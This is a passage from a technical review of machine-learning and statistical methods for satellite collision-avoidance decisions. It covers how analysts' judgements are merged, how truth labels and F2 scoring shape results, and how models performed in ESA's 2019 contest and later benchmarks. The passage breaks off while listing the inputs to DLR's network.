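To combine two analysts' judgements, the method multiplies each of the first analyst's numbers by each of the second's. A product of go with go, or of go with undecided, counts towards go, and no-go works the same way. A product of go with no-go is a contradiction. The method discards the contradictions, whose sum is called the conflict, and rescales the remaining products so that they again add up to one.

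Suppose one analyst is confident of a go (0.95 go, 0.05 undecided) and another is equally confident of a no-go (0.95 no-go, 0.05 undecided):

- conflict: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025
- go: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- no-go: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- undecided: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Removing the conflict leaves a total of 0.0975, and dividing the remaining values by that total gives about 0.49 for go, 0.49 for no-go and 0.03 undecided. The even split rightly marks the event as contentious. But the undecided share is now smaller than either analyst's was, even though the two flatly contradict each other, so the conflict figure is still needed to show how much they disagreed.

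With more than two analysts, the side whose undecided shares have the smaller product wins. Two confident go judgments (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025) outweigh one confident no-go (0.05), and the merged support for go is about 0.95. If a fourth analyst adds another confident no-go, the result is a tie.

The table of weights favours no-go. A go decision for a "potentially critical" event gets a weight of only 0.60, because Ravi and colleagues take it to rest on a guess that later messages will look worse. A no-go decision for a "risky" event gets 0.95, however hard the decision was. Three gos at 0.60 leave an undecided product of 0.064 (0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40), compared with 0.05 for one no-go at 0.95, so the single no-go outweighs the three gos by 0.55 to 0.42.

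Merging the decisions of all six analysts gave 2 go, 26 no-go and 2 uncertain, whereas the average analyst had chosen go 9.5 times. Any form of voting would produce some of that drop, because go decisions were in the minority, but the weights probably contributed to it. Event 23, which had split the analysts three to three, came out as no-go rather than uncertain.

Ravi and colleagues then left out one of the six analysts, Analyst 6, whose higher threshold had shifted nearly every event towards no-go. This tripled the number of go results to 6. The other 24 were no-go, and none were uncertain.

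Ravi and colleagues suggest that merged decisions could serve as the truth for training a model. That seems unwise for borderline events, because a merged label mixes several policies into one that no operator has adopted. Analyst 6, for example, read the data correctly but applied a different organisation's policy, and the operator who will use the model should decide whether to include that policy. Ravi and colleagues also propose using the method to find contentious events, which is more useful, provided that somebody looks at the original votes too.

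We also can't check the merged decisions against what happened, because the events were altered and never took place in that form. Real outcomes would have helped little, since thirty events at a Pc of 1e-4 produce 0.003 collisions on average. Analyst 1 and Analyst 6 would both almost certainly have seen 30 safe passes.

### The earlier exercise at DLR

Before the survey, DLR had already used analysts' decisions as training data. *AI for Collision Avoidance* (Ravi, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) describes how several analysts at DLR's German Space Operations Center sorted the same conjunction data messages (CDMs) into "maneuver recommended" and "not recommended". The messages had a collision probability (Pc) on the order of 1e-4, high enough to worry an operator but too low to always justify a manoeuvre. For each event, the analysts recorded which features had determined their decision.

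Colleagues at this one centre sometimes reached opposite conclusions from the same message, so differences between organisations cannot fully explain the disagreement in the later survey. The DLR team considered the disputed events the most interesting and wanted any automated system to handle them appropriately.

The set grew to 200 events with Pc near 1e-4, and Ravi, Zollo and Fiedler (2023), in *AI for Satellite Collision Avoidance*, used the analysts' answers to train several models. In one model, Pc ranked 14th of 16 inputs by importance. The team had picked events with nearly the same Pc, so Pc did little to distinguish them. A model trained only on borderline events may therefore learn to neglect Pc, even though Pc decides most other cases.

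Two hundred events are also few for a neural network. Ravi and colleagues judged that labelling thousands by hand would be too tedious, so they simulated 8,000 events for the 2025 study. In the master's thesis *Artificial Intelligence-Based Risk Assessment and Maneuver Decision-Making for Satellite Conjunctions* (2025), which had a DLR supervisor, Cozzolino also concluded that a model has to train on synthetic encounters whose danger is known.

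## How are false alarms and missed conjunctions counted?

To count errors, evaluators need a correct answer to compare each decision with. Collisions are so rare that almost every no-go looks right afterwards if it is judged by whether the objects collided. Carpenter and colleagues count only one missed conjunction so far, the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

A go decision is even harder to score, because once the satellite moves, the operator does not learn whether its old path was safe. Researchers often leave such events out. When Uriot and colleagues prepared ESA's archive, they deleted every message from before a manoeuvre, since the final probability of collision (Pc) no longer followed from those messages. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Collision Risk Prediction in Low Earth Orbit*, Abay, Caldas and colleagues used a larger set of ESA data and kept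 only events where they could confirm that no manoeuvre had taken place. Both archives therefore underrepresent the events that operators found most dangerous.

### Four truth labels

Researchers score decisions against a truth label, the outcome they agree to treat as correct. The label can be based on an actual collision, the last Pc before the time of closest approach (TCA), an analyst's decision, or a simulated pass within a chosen distance.

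An invented event shows how these labels can conflict. A satellite and a piece of debris have a combined radius of 10 metres. At the decision deadline, the predicted miss is 500 metres and the position uncertainty σ is 1,000 metres. Pc is 4.4e-5, below the usual threshold of 1e-4, so the software returns no-go. In the final message before TCA, the predicted miss is still 500 metres, but σ has fallen to 200 metres and Pc is 5.5e-5. The objects then pass 40 metres apart.

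| Truth label | The event counts as | The no-go was |
|---|---|---|
| Actual collision | safe | right |
| Last Pc, dangerous from 1e-4 | safe | right |
| Last Pc, dangerous from 1e-6 | dangerous | wrong |
| Analyst who moves only if Pc exceeds 1e-4 | safe | right |
| Analyst who also moves if better tracking could raise Pc above 1e-4 | dangerous | wrong |
| Simulated pass within 50 metres | dangerous | wrong |

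Many studies count an event as dangerous if its last Pc, which Uriot and colleagues treat as the best available knowledge of the event, reaches a chosen cut-off. In ESA's archive of 15,321 events, 30 ended with a Pc of at least 1e-4 and 515 with at least 1e-6. Uriot and colleagues chose 1e-6 partly to have more dangerous events to work with. *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (2026) still uses 1e-6, although most operators manoeuvre at a level a hundred times higher.

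The number of events above a Pc threshold also depends on how Pc is calculated. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, examined 76,225 real events from NASA. With a standard hard-body radius of 20 metres, 503 had a Pc above 1e-4. With a radius set for each mission, the number fell to 318, and a different Pc formula with the same mission radii gave 268.

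A label based on Pc also has the weaknesses of Pc. As calculated earlier, a direct hit with a σ of 200 metres has a Pc below 1e-4 about 8% of the time, and would then be labelled safe. A model could predict the last Pc perfectly and still miss those collisions. Lowering the cut-off to 1e-6 reduces the share to 0.08%, but many more harmless events are then labelled dangerous.

If the label is an analyst's decision, the test measures agreement with that analyst. Ravi and colleagues accept that their 30 survey events have no definitive right answer. On Event 23, where the analysts split evenly, a no-go is scored as right or wrong depending on which analyst's answer is used as the label.

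In a simulation, the true outcome is known exactly. Ravi and colleagues first fixed where the two objects would be at TCA, then traced their paths back 65 hours and generated artificial radar measurements for that period. In half of their 8,000 events the objects pass within 50 metres of each other, and in the other half they miss by up to 500 metres. They call the first half collisions, but most are only very close passes. If the combined radius is 10 metres and the passes are spread evenly over a circle of 50-metre radius, about one in 25 is an actual collision. The simulation also leaves out unexpected forces such as those from solar storms, so its tracking errors are more predictable than real ones.

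### The confusion matrix

Once each event has a label, every decision falls into one of four groups. Statisticians arrange the counts in a table called a confusion matrix:

| Decision | Label: dangerous | Label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Go | correct go (true positive, TP) | false alarm (false positive, FP) |
| No-go | missed conjunction (false negative, FN) | correct no-go (true negative, TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

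- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of dangerous events that get a go
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of gos that are for dangerous events
- false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe events that get a go
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all events

Suppose 20 of 1,000 events are dangerous, and a classifier returns "go" (manoeuvre) for 18 of them and for 49 of the 980 safe events. Its recall is 90% and its false alarm rate is only 5%, but its precision is 18/67, or 27%, so nearly three in four of its manoeuvres would be unnecessary.

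The names of the errors can also mislead. Carpenter and colleagues use a collision as the null hypothesis, so their "false positive", or Type I error, is a missed conjunction. Elkantassi and colleagues use "Type I error" for a false alarm, although the two papers share three authors.

### What F2 assumes about costs

A single score makes it easier to rank classifiers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision p and recall r, which is low if either of them is low. Both F1 and F2 come from a general formula with a weight β:

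F(β) = (1 + β²) · p · r / (β² · p + r)

F1 sets β to 1. F2 sets it to 2, which gives more weight to recall. In counts, F2 is

F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP)

For the classifier above, F1 is 0.41 and F2 is 0.61. Uriot and colleagues used F2 to help score ESA's competition because a missed conjunction is far worse than a false alarm. They concede that their metric is partly subjective.

The formula for F2 seems to make one missed conjunction as bad as four false alarms, but the real exchange rate changes with the score. The number of dangerous events, TP + FN, is fixed. Finding one more of them therefore adds 5 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, while k extra false alarms add k to the denominator. F2 stays the same if 5/(1 + k) equals F2, so

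k = 5/F2 − 1

Under the F2 score, one more detection is worth four false alarms when the classifier is nearly perfect, about seven when the score is 0.61, and nearly 16 when it is 0.3. But a missed conjunction does not become more harmful to an operator, relative to a false alarm, when the software gets worse.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. Abay and colleagues compared the naive baseline, which assumes that the last known Pc will not change, with a neural network trained to recognise that baseline's false alarms. The baseline had the higher F2 (0.638 against 0.631) and the network had the higher F1 (0.552 against 0.497). Based on their recall and precision, for every 100 dangerous events, the baseline finds about 79 and raises 139 false alarms, while the network finds about 70 and raises 82. The baseline therefore raises about six more false alarms for each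 extra event it detects, so the better choice depends on whether the operator would accept that many.

An operator's own threshold roughly indicates how bad they consider a collision compared with a manoeuvre. If they manoeuvre whenever the expected loss from a collision exceeds the loss from moving, a threshold of 1e-4 means they consider a collision as bad as 10,000 manoeuvres. Failing to act on an event with a Pc of 1e-3 then has an expected loss equal to that of ten manoeuvres, and failing to act at 1e-6 has a hundredth of the loss of one. If the truth label counts everything from 1e-6 upwards as dangerous, these two errors count equally in F2. It would be better to add up the operator's losses.

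### Base rates and accuracy

The base rate π is the share of all events that are dangerous. Take N events and a classifier with recall r and false alarm rate f. There are πN dangerous events, and the classifier gives a go for rπN of them. It also gives a go for f(1 − π)N of the safe ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

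The table applies this to the invented classifier, which has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the accuracy of software that never manoeuvres.

| Base rate | Example | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy if always no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | balanced simulation | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 3.4% | ESA archive, last Pc of at least 1e-6 | 39% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| 0.2% | ESA archive, last Pc of at least 1e-4 | 3.4% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
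| 0.0001% | actual collisions, in order of magnitude | 0.002% | 95.0% | 99.9999% |

When the base rate is low, accuracy is almost equal to the share of safe events for which the software correctly calls for no manoeuvre. Software that never calls for a manoeuvre has zero recall but is more accurate than the classifier in every row except the first. To reach 50% precision at a base rate of 0.2%, the classifier could raise a false alarm for only about one in 570 safe events.

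The formula gives a reliable precision only if r and f come from events like those the operator will face, so one cannot simply combine f from one set of events with π from another. In the simulation by Ravi and colleagues, every safe event is a miss of less than 500 metres, which is hard to tell from a dangerous pass. Most real conjunctions are easier to classify, so the same classifier would probably have a lower false alarm rate on them.

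The choice of events can change a rule's score considerably. In ESA's competition, the same naive baseline had an F2 of 0.411 on the training events and 0.739 on the test events. Uriot and colleagues had put 150 of the 216 eligible high-risk events into the test set, and a higher base rate raises precision and therefore F2.

### Pc against a test of the miss distance

Most classifiers produce a score, which the software compares with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous events but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The base rate does not affect the curve, so researchers can use the curve to compare two scores on an artificial mix of events.

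Carpenter and colleagues used such curves to compare Pc with a significance measure, or P-value. To calculate it, they suppose that the objects will just touch and work out how often tracking errors alone would produce a prediction at least as far from a collision as the one observed. A high value means that the data cannot rule out a collision. For small objects with equal uncertainty in both directions, a simple version of the test gives

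P-value = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the predicted miss distance. Pc is the same quantity multiplied by R²/2σ², the factor that causes dilution. The P-value lacks that factor, so worse tracking can only raise it. For a predicted miss of 500 metres, it is 0.04 at a σ of 200 metres and 0.88 at 1,000 metres.

For the test, Carpenter and colleagues selected 19,317 real encounters with at least 20 conjunction data messages (CDMs) each. They made two artificial cases from the last message of each encounter, a hit and a miss. For the hit, they moved the second object to the same place as the first at the time of closest approach, then added random errors that matched the covariance in the message. For the miss, they moved the second object to a fraction s of its original distance from the first. With s at 0.1, for example, a miss of 5 kilometres would become one of 500 metres. If this put the object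 inside the hard-body radius, they moved it out to the edge. A smaller s makes hits and misses harder to tell apart.

Both measures separated hits from misses well when s was large, but when s was small, the P-value had a higher detection rate than Pc at every false alarm rate. The paper shows the size of this gap only as curves.

Two invented cases, both with a radius of 10 metres, help explain the result. In the first, the objects are on course for a direct hit, but the predicted miss is 589 metres and σ is 500 metres, which gives a Pc of 1e-4 and a P-value of 0.5. In the second, the objects will miss by 150 metres, as predicted, and σ is 50 metres, which gives a Pc of 2.2e-4 and a P-value of 0.01. Pc is higher for the miss than for the hit because poor tracking lowers Pc in the first case.

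Carpenter and colleagues consider the result unsurprising, citing the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best way to decide between two fully specified explanations is to compare how likely each makes the data. But that comparison requires a description of both the misses and the hits. Suppose that true misses are equally likely anywhere in an area much wider than σ. The ratio of the two likelihoods is then proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²)/σ², which for objects of a given size is proportional to Pc. On such events, Pc would be the better measure. The result therefore depends on which misses go into the test, and a small s produces misses far closer than most real ones. Carpenter and colleagues warn that their synthetic results may not carry over to operations.

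A P-value threshold of 1% misses about 1% of direct hits regardless of σ. With a Pc threshold, the share missed grows with σ², so the missed collisions are concentrated among poorly tracked objects. An operator who wants equal protection for every satellite has a reason to prefer the P-value, even if Pc would catch more collisions overall for the same number of false alarms.

That protection requires many more manoeuvres. Elkantassi and colleagues cross-tabulated the two measures for about 75,000 of the NASA events, using the last data available around 12 hours before TCA. Pc was at least 1e-4 in 315 of them. The P-value exceeded 1e-4 in 11,576 events, including all 315. Raising its threshold to 0.1 cut the number to 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.01, which lies between these two and would therefore flag between 7% and 15% of all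 the events, too many for any operator to manoeuvre each time.

Elkantassi and colleagues call the 79 events "missed detections" but warn against taking the name literally. None of the conjunctions in the data ended in a collision, so these are only events where the two measures disagree. The researchers also recalculated both measures with every covariance divided by 100, which makes σ ten times smaller. The number of events with a P-value above 1e-4 fell to 1,791, so most of the extra alarms come from large uncertainty.

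### Calibration

A ROC curve shows only how well a score ranks events. Multiplying every Pc by 50 would leave the curve unchanged, but the values would no longer be accurate probabilities. Pc is calibrated if collisions happen at the predicted rate, so that about one in 10,000 conjunctions with a Pc of 1e-4 ends in a collision. Calibration matters most for software that compares its output with a fixed threshold, because the threshold has its intended meaning only if the output is calibrated.

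Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram, which groups predictions of similar size and compares the average prediction in each group with how often the event happened. In *Beyond the Cube*, Medhin and Servadio (2026) did this for a method that long-term debris models use to estimate collisions. The method divides space into cubes and gives a collision probability only to pairs of objects in the same cube. They simulated the objects' motion to find out which pairs collided, then fitted a line through the groups on logarithmic scales. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and the standard cube method gave 1.13.

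Adding a second, shifted set of cubes cut the share of overlooked pairs from 7.1% to 0.55%, but the slope only improved to 1.10. When Medhin and Servadio also corrected the probability for the distance between the objects, the slope was 0.98, close to 1. Finding more of the dangerous pairs did little to make the probabilities accurate, and a classifier could likewise improve its recall without making its probabilities much more accurate.

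Nobody appears to have published such a diagram for operational conjunctions, and the NASA data show why it would be difficult. The 76,225 events had an average Pc of 1.8e-5 with mission-specific radii. If those values were accurate, we would expect about 1.4 collisions in total, with about a one-in-four chance of none. The absence of collisions is therefore very weak evidence about calibration, especially since some operators may have manoeuvred in response to the warnings.

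Another common check is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), a study of collision risk for ground robots, describes the score as a standard tool in statistics and machine learning. The score is of little help for actual satellite collisions because they are so rare. If one conjunction in a million ends in a collision, a forecaster who always predicts zero scores 0.000001, and one who always predicts the correct rate of one in a million scores almost the same.

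Researchers can test calibration more easily against a simulated label or the last computed probability of collision (Pc) than against real collisions, because the first two supply enough dangerous events. But a calibrated probability of passing within 50 metres is not the probability of a collision. If a model is calibrated on a simulation where half the events are dangerous, its probabilities will be far too high for real conjunctions unless someone corrects them for the base rate.

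### Errors by distance from the threshold

A total error rate depends heavily on the share of test events that are borderline. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of events whose Pc lies within a factor of three of the threshold and on 0.1% of all others. If one event in 200 is borderline, its accuracy is about 99.75%. On a test made up only of borderline events, the same classifier would score 70%.

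A better report would group events by how far Pc was from the threshold at the time of the decision, measured in powers of ten, and give the errors for each group. It should use Pc at that moment because the operator does not yet know the final value. With a threshold of 1e-4, events at 1e-5 and 1e-3 are both one power of ten away. Diluted events need their own group.

How serious an error is depends on the final Pc, so a report should give that too. If events are labelled by whether their final Pc is above 1e-4, a no-go counts as one error whether the event ends just above that cut-off or at 1e-2, where the risk is nearly a hundred times higher. Two classifiers can therefore have the same recall even if one misses only events just above the cut-off and the other misses only events at 1e-2.

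Studies of conjunction classifiers rarely report errors on borderline cases separately. Ravi et al. and Abay et al. each give one recall and one precision for the whole test set. Uriot et al. come closest, noting that most of the high-risk events the naive baseline missed in the training data had a last known Pc only slightly below the cut-off of 1e-6.

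## Can a model forecast which side of the threshold an event will end on?

Operators usually start planning a manoeuvre about two days before the time of closest approach (TCA). The best estimate of the probability of collision (Pc) comes in the last conjunction data message (CDM), which may arrive only hours before the encounter. If a model could forecast that last value, operators could drop harmless events early and start work on the dangerous ones. The task is to predict the Pc in the final CDM from the CDMs available two days before TCA.

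The simplest forecast is the naive baseline, which assumes that Pc will stay at its current value. Uriot and colleagues point out that no forecast can beat it if the data follow a random walk, in which past steps don't help predict the next one. Pc is not quite a random walk, but learned models have so far improved on the baseline only slightly.

### How much of the final value is predictable

The position uncertainty σ shrinks between the two-day mark and the last message, and a model can partly predict by how much. The predicted miss distance also shifts, but if the tracking network computed the earlier orbit well, nobody can predict the direction of the shift, because the estimate would already correct for any known error.

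The earlier example had a hard-body radius of 10 metres, a predicted miss of 500 metres and a σ of 500 metres, which gives a Pc of 1.2e-4. Suppose tracking will cut σ to 200 metres by the last message. The final Pc will exceed 1e-4 only if the new predicted miss is below about 450 metres. New predictions will scatter around the old one with a standard deviation of √(500² − 200²), or about 458 metres, in each direction of the encounter plane, so the chance of a predicted miss below 450 metres is about 24%. If σ starts at 1,000 metres, where Pc is 4.4e-5, the chance is about 9%.

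The naive baseline puts the first event above the threshold and the second below it. The best yes-or-no forecast is "below" for both, and it will be wrong about one time in four for the first event. Without information about the orbit errors that the covariance leaves out, no model can improve on that forecast, and at best it can give the correct odds. The example also shows why the baseline raises so many false alarms, because most events that look dangerous two days out turn out to be safe.

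### ESA's 2019 contest

ESA tested this in 2019 with a public competition, the Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge. Over two months, 96 teams submitted 862 sets of forecasts. The archive contained 199,082 conjunction data messages with 103 attributes each, but 9,505 of its 15,321 events had a final collision probability of 1e-30 or lower. Only 30 events were above 1e-4, so a random fifth of the archive would have contained about six of them, too few for a useful comparison. ESA therefore set the boundary for "high risk" at 1e-6.

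A test event needed at least two CDMs, the first at least two days before TCA and the last within one day of it. Teams saw only the CDMs from at least two days before TCA. ESA put most of the eligible high-risk events in the test set, which contained 150 of them and 2,017 low-risk events. As a result, 6.9% of the test events were high-risk, compared with 0.8% of the 8,293 training events that met the same conditions.

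ESA scored each entry by dividing its squared error by its F2, so a lower score was better:

score = MSE / F2

F2 covered the whole test set. The mean squared error (MSE) covered only the 150 high-risk events and used the base-10 logarithm of Pc, so a forecast ten times too low had an error of 1. The naive baseline had an MSE of 0.513, so it was typically off by a factor of about five. Only 12 teams beat its score.

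| Forecast | MSE | F2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 0.513 | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| sesc (1st) | 0.407 | 0.733 | 0.556 |
| dietmarw (2nd) | 0.437 | 0.765 | 0.571 |
| Magpies (3rd) | 0.441 | 0.753 | 0.585 |
| Spacemeister (10th) | 0.479 | 0.738 | 0.649 |

All of the top ten had a lower squared error than the baseline, meaning they better predicted the final risk of dangerous events. But four of them, including the winner, had a worse F2 than the baseline, which is ESA's measure of how well a model tells dangerous events from safe ones.

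### Forecasts placed beside the boundary

Because the squared error ignored low-risk events, a team's exact forecast for an event it considered safe mattered only if the event turned out to be high-risk. Suppose a team expected a final Pc of 1e-9 and the true value was 1e-5. Submitting 1e-9 gave a squared error of 16. Submitting a value just under the boundary, such as 10^−6.001, gave an error of about 1 and still classed the event as low-risk.

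The best strategy was therefore to give every supposedly safe event the same forecast, about 9.98e-7. Teams had to discover this trick themselves. Uriot and colleagues later applied it to everyone's results to make them comparable, and they regret not building it into the score. The trick does no harm in a contest, but an operator could not use such forecasts to tell a borderline event from one with a Pc of 1e-30.

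The winning team, sesc, began with automated machine learning and scored between 0.83 and 1.0 on the test set, worse than the baseline. It then wrote rules by hand. The main ones changed the last known Pc as follows:

| Last known Pc | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 5e-8 to 4e-7 | 1e-5 |
| 4e-7 to 9.1e-7 | 2.5e-6 |
| 9.1e-7 to 1e-6 | 1.1e-6 |
| 1e-4 to 3.2e-4 | 1e-4 |
| above 3.2e-4 | 3.2e-4 |

Another rule treated any event with a miss distance above 30 kilometres as low-risk. The team also adjusted some forecasts by hand. In a survey of 22 teams after the contest, sesc was among the 30% that reported finding high-risk test events by trial and error, using the scores that ESA returned after each submission.

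In the first three rows, a lower last Pc leads to a higher forecast. This makes little sense as a description of risk, but it fits the way forecasts were scored. Only events that ended high-risk counted toward the squared error, so the best forecast for a doubtful event was a guess at how high its Pc would be if it did cross the threshold.

Together, the second and third rows amount to lowering the cut-off for flagging an event from 1e-6 to 4e-7. That change alone raised the baseline's F2 on the test set from 0.739 to 0.764, nearly matching the best F2 among the top ten teams (0.765). On the training set, where dangerous events were rarer, the same change lowered F2 from 0.411 to 0.392. Adding the rule in the first row cut F2 on the test set to 0.738, but the overall score improved because the squared error fell.

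Sesc's rules did not generalize to other data. When Uriot and colleagues tested them on 505 new random splits of the archive, the rules averaged an F2 of 0.516, below the naive baseline's 0.600.

### What the models learned

After the contest, the organisers trained 5,000 gradient-boosting models using the original split between training and test events. A gradient-boosting model is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. The models predicted how much Pc would change after the last visible CDM. Only two of the 5,000 beat the baseline's F2 on both the training and test events, and models that did better on the training events tended to do worse on the test events.

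The way the data was split into training and test sets partly explains the poor results. The organisers randomly split the 10,460 eligible events 10,000 times, keeping the share of high-risk events equal in both sets, and trained 100 models on each split. When they held back a fifth of the events for testing, 68% of the models beat the baseline's F2 score on both the training and test sets.

However, the gain was small. The models averaged an F2 of 0.607, 1.3% above the baseline's 0.600. The baseline's F2 had a standard deviation of 0.044 across splits, almost six times the gain, so the score depended far more on which 43 or so high-risk events were in the test set than on which forecast was used.

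Uriot and colleagues call this the strongest evidence yet that machine learning can find general patterns in such data, and report a probability of about 2 in 10²² that the difference arose by chance. That probability is too low because they calculated it as if the 505 splits were separate experiments, when all of them reuse the same 216 eligible high-risk events. The improvement may well be real, but a new set of events would be a much better test than reshuffling the same ones again.

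They also argue that a gain of 1% could be "transformative" when the satellites are worth millions. That depends on whether the model found more dangerous events or merely raised fewer false alarms, and we can't tell which from F2 alone. It also depends on where the boundary lies, because an extra detection at a final Pc of 1e-6 prevents very little expected loss.

The patterns the models learned are plausible. The last known Pc accounted for 29% of the models' improvement in fit during training, and the covariance scaling factor K, which shows whether an event is diluted, accounted for 23%. As the example above shows, the odds of ending above the threshold depend on how much σ can still shrink, which K partly indicates. The debris object's properties contributed 23% and those of the ESA satellite contributed 9%. This is encouraging, because a model that relied mainly on the satellite might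 only have learned patterns specific to particular missions.

The order of the messages seems to add little. Of the teams surveyed, 65% ignored it and used summaries or just the latest CDM. It would not have helped with the hardest cases either. The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk events and raised the same 62 false alarms. In the examples the organisers plotted, Pc jumped from one extreme to the other with no visible trend beforehand. Position and velocity uncertainties were large in these events, and the organisers suggest forecasting a range of values instead of a single number. *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes a network that does this, trained on the ESA archive.

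### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

A larger archive might have given learned models a clearer advantage. Abay and colleagues, at the Portuguese company Neuraspace, had 119,852 events from ESA's satellites, nearly eight times as many as the contest. They kept the contest's two-day cut and 1e-6 boundary, trained on 80% of the events and tested on the rest. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

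| Method | Precision | Recall | Found per 100 high-risk events | False alarms per 100 high-risk events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 0.362 | 0.791 | 79 | 139 |
| Siamese network | 0.458 | 0.696 | 70 | 82 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.329 | 0.839 | 84 | 171 |
| CatBoost | 0.264 | 0.839 | 84 | 234 |

None of the models improved on the baseline in both precision and recall. Two of them failed to do so because of how the team built them.

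A Siamese network learns to measure how similar two events are. It is trained on three events at a time, two of one kind and one of the other, and its weights are adjusted until the matching pair lies closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. Abay and colleagues applied the network only to events that the baseline had flagged, so it can remove flags but not add them, and its recall cannot exceed the baseline's.

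Linear discriminant analysis separates two groups with a weighted sum of the inputs. The team trained it to find events that the baseline had wrongly called low-risk, which raised recall but added false alarms. CatBoost, a gradient boosting method, classified events directly, with extra weight on the rare high-risk class. It found the same share of dangerous events as the linear method but raised about 60 more false alarms per 100 dangerous events, so there is little reason to prefer it.

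The linear method raised between six and seven more false alarms than the baseline for each extra event it found. The ratio was nearly the same between the baseline and the Siamese network. The models may therefore have achieved little more than an operator could by raising or lowering the baseline's cut-off. The benchmark gives results for the baseline at only one cut-off, so we cannot check this. In the ESA contest, a lower cut-off was enough to match the best team.

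The differences are also based on few events. The baseline correctly flagged 186 high-risk events in the training set. The test set was a quarter the size of the training set. If it had a similar proportion of high-risk events, it contained about 60, and the linear method found about three more of them than the baseline did.

### Forecasting the covariance instead

A model that forecasts Pc directly has only a few hundred high-risk events to learn from. In *Implementation and Comparison of Data-Based Methods for Collision Avoidance in Satellite Operations*, Metz, Letizia and Simon tried to avoid this problem by forecasting the debris object's position uncertainty and computing Pc from it with ESA's usual formula. Every event, safe or not, has a covariance describing this uncertainty, so all 18,702 events in their version of the archive could serve as examples. Uncertainty also depends on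 physical conditions such as altitude, and a model might learn that relationship.

A random forest, which averages the answers of 100 decision trees, and a neural network designed for sequences both had a typical error of about 6.6 kilometres when forecasting the along-track uncertainty. That error is large compared with the cut-offs of 10 and 18 kilometres that two of the analysts surveyed by Ravi and colleagues used for the same quantity. The forest could use all the inputs but relied almost entirely on earlier values of the along-track uncertainty, which were the only inputs the network received.

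Both models failed on the same type of event. A radar observes the debris once, and the next several CDMs update only the data on ESA's satellite, so the uncertainty about the debris hardly changes. After the two-day mark, a radar observes the debris again and the uncertainty drops sharply. To predict the drop, a model would need the time of the next observation. Operators know little about this timing because the US network decides what to track and when. Only 49% of the CDMs contained new data on the debris.

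When Metz and colleagues turned the forest's forecasts into Pc, they caught 72 of 95 high-risk events and raised 35 false alarms among 2,456 low-risk ones. The resulting precision of 67% and recall of 76% look much better than the Neuraspace results. But they took the satellite's own position and uncertainty from the final CDM, which does not yet exist two days before TCA, reasoning that operators know their own satellites well. They also don't report a result for the naive baseline on the same events, and its F2 varies too much between test sets for us to use a figure from another one.

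They then used the spread of the forest's predictions to compute a range for Pc. For most high-risk events, the lower end of the range, the 5th percentile, fell to 1e-30, the lowest value the archive records. An operator would learn only that the event might or might not be dangerous, which may be all one can know at that point. In *Predicting the Position Uncertainty at the Time of Closest Approach*, Guimarães, Soares and Manfletti (2023) addressed the same problem with diffusion models, which learn to generate plausible data from random noise.

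### Testing on later events and newer models

*Should I stay or should I go?* (Pérez Hernández, Lubián-Arenillas and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model trained on past years would still work in later ones, which the ESA and Neuraspace studies don't do. The model forecasts whether an event's alert level will rise, fall or stay the same. The researchers used about 160,000 events from Spain's space surveillance centre, training the model on data from before 1 March 2021 and testing it on data from after that date. Splitting the data by date matches how an operator would use a model and exposes errors caused by changes in solar activity or tracking that a random split would hide.

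However, they also used the test data to choose the model type and settings, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new events. The naive forecast is hard to beat here too, because the level stayed the same in 84% of the samples.

*Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* presents a newer model, using 1,075 events from the Turkish space institute TÜBİTAK UZAY. One part of the network detects changes between neighbouring CDMs, and another processes the whole series. On 133 test events, the model identified 13 of the 16 with a Pc of at least 1e-6 and raised five false alarms. With only 16 dangerous events, the true recall could be anywhere between about 55% and 95%, so the question remains open.

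The task was also easier than ESA's. The model predicts the next CDM, often only eight hours ahead, and in the published examples it was given every CDM except the last. By then it may be too late to manoeuvre. The paper doesn't compare the model with a naive baseline, which should be especially strong over such a short interval.

One of its examples shows that a good score at 1e-6 doesn't guarantee correct forecasts at the threshold operators use. The model forecast a Pc of 1.95e-5, and the next message gave 1.23e-4. The test counts this as a correct detection because both values are above 1e-6, but an operator with a threshold of 1e-4 would have taken the forecast as a no-go.

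## How do classifiers that choose go or no-go perform?

Some researchers train a model to make the go or no-go decision directly, rather than to forecast the final probability of collision (Pc) and leave the decision to someone else. The best-documented example is the network from Ravi and colleagues' 2025 study. On simulated conjunctions, it found 93% of the dangerous events, far more than rules copied from analysts did, but it also gave a go for almost one in five of the safe ones. NASA tried several kinds of model on its own archive and concluded that they were not ready to make the decision alone.

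### How DLR's network reaches a decision

The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. It uses three successive conjunction data messages (CDMs), the last of them about 1.5 days before the time of closest approach (TCA). Ravi and colleagues settled on three because the rules they had derived from the analysts' answers needed no more. From each CDM, the software takes ten numbers:

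- Pc, maximum Pc and the covariance scaling factor K
- the time left until TCA
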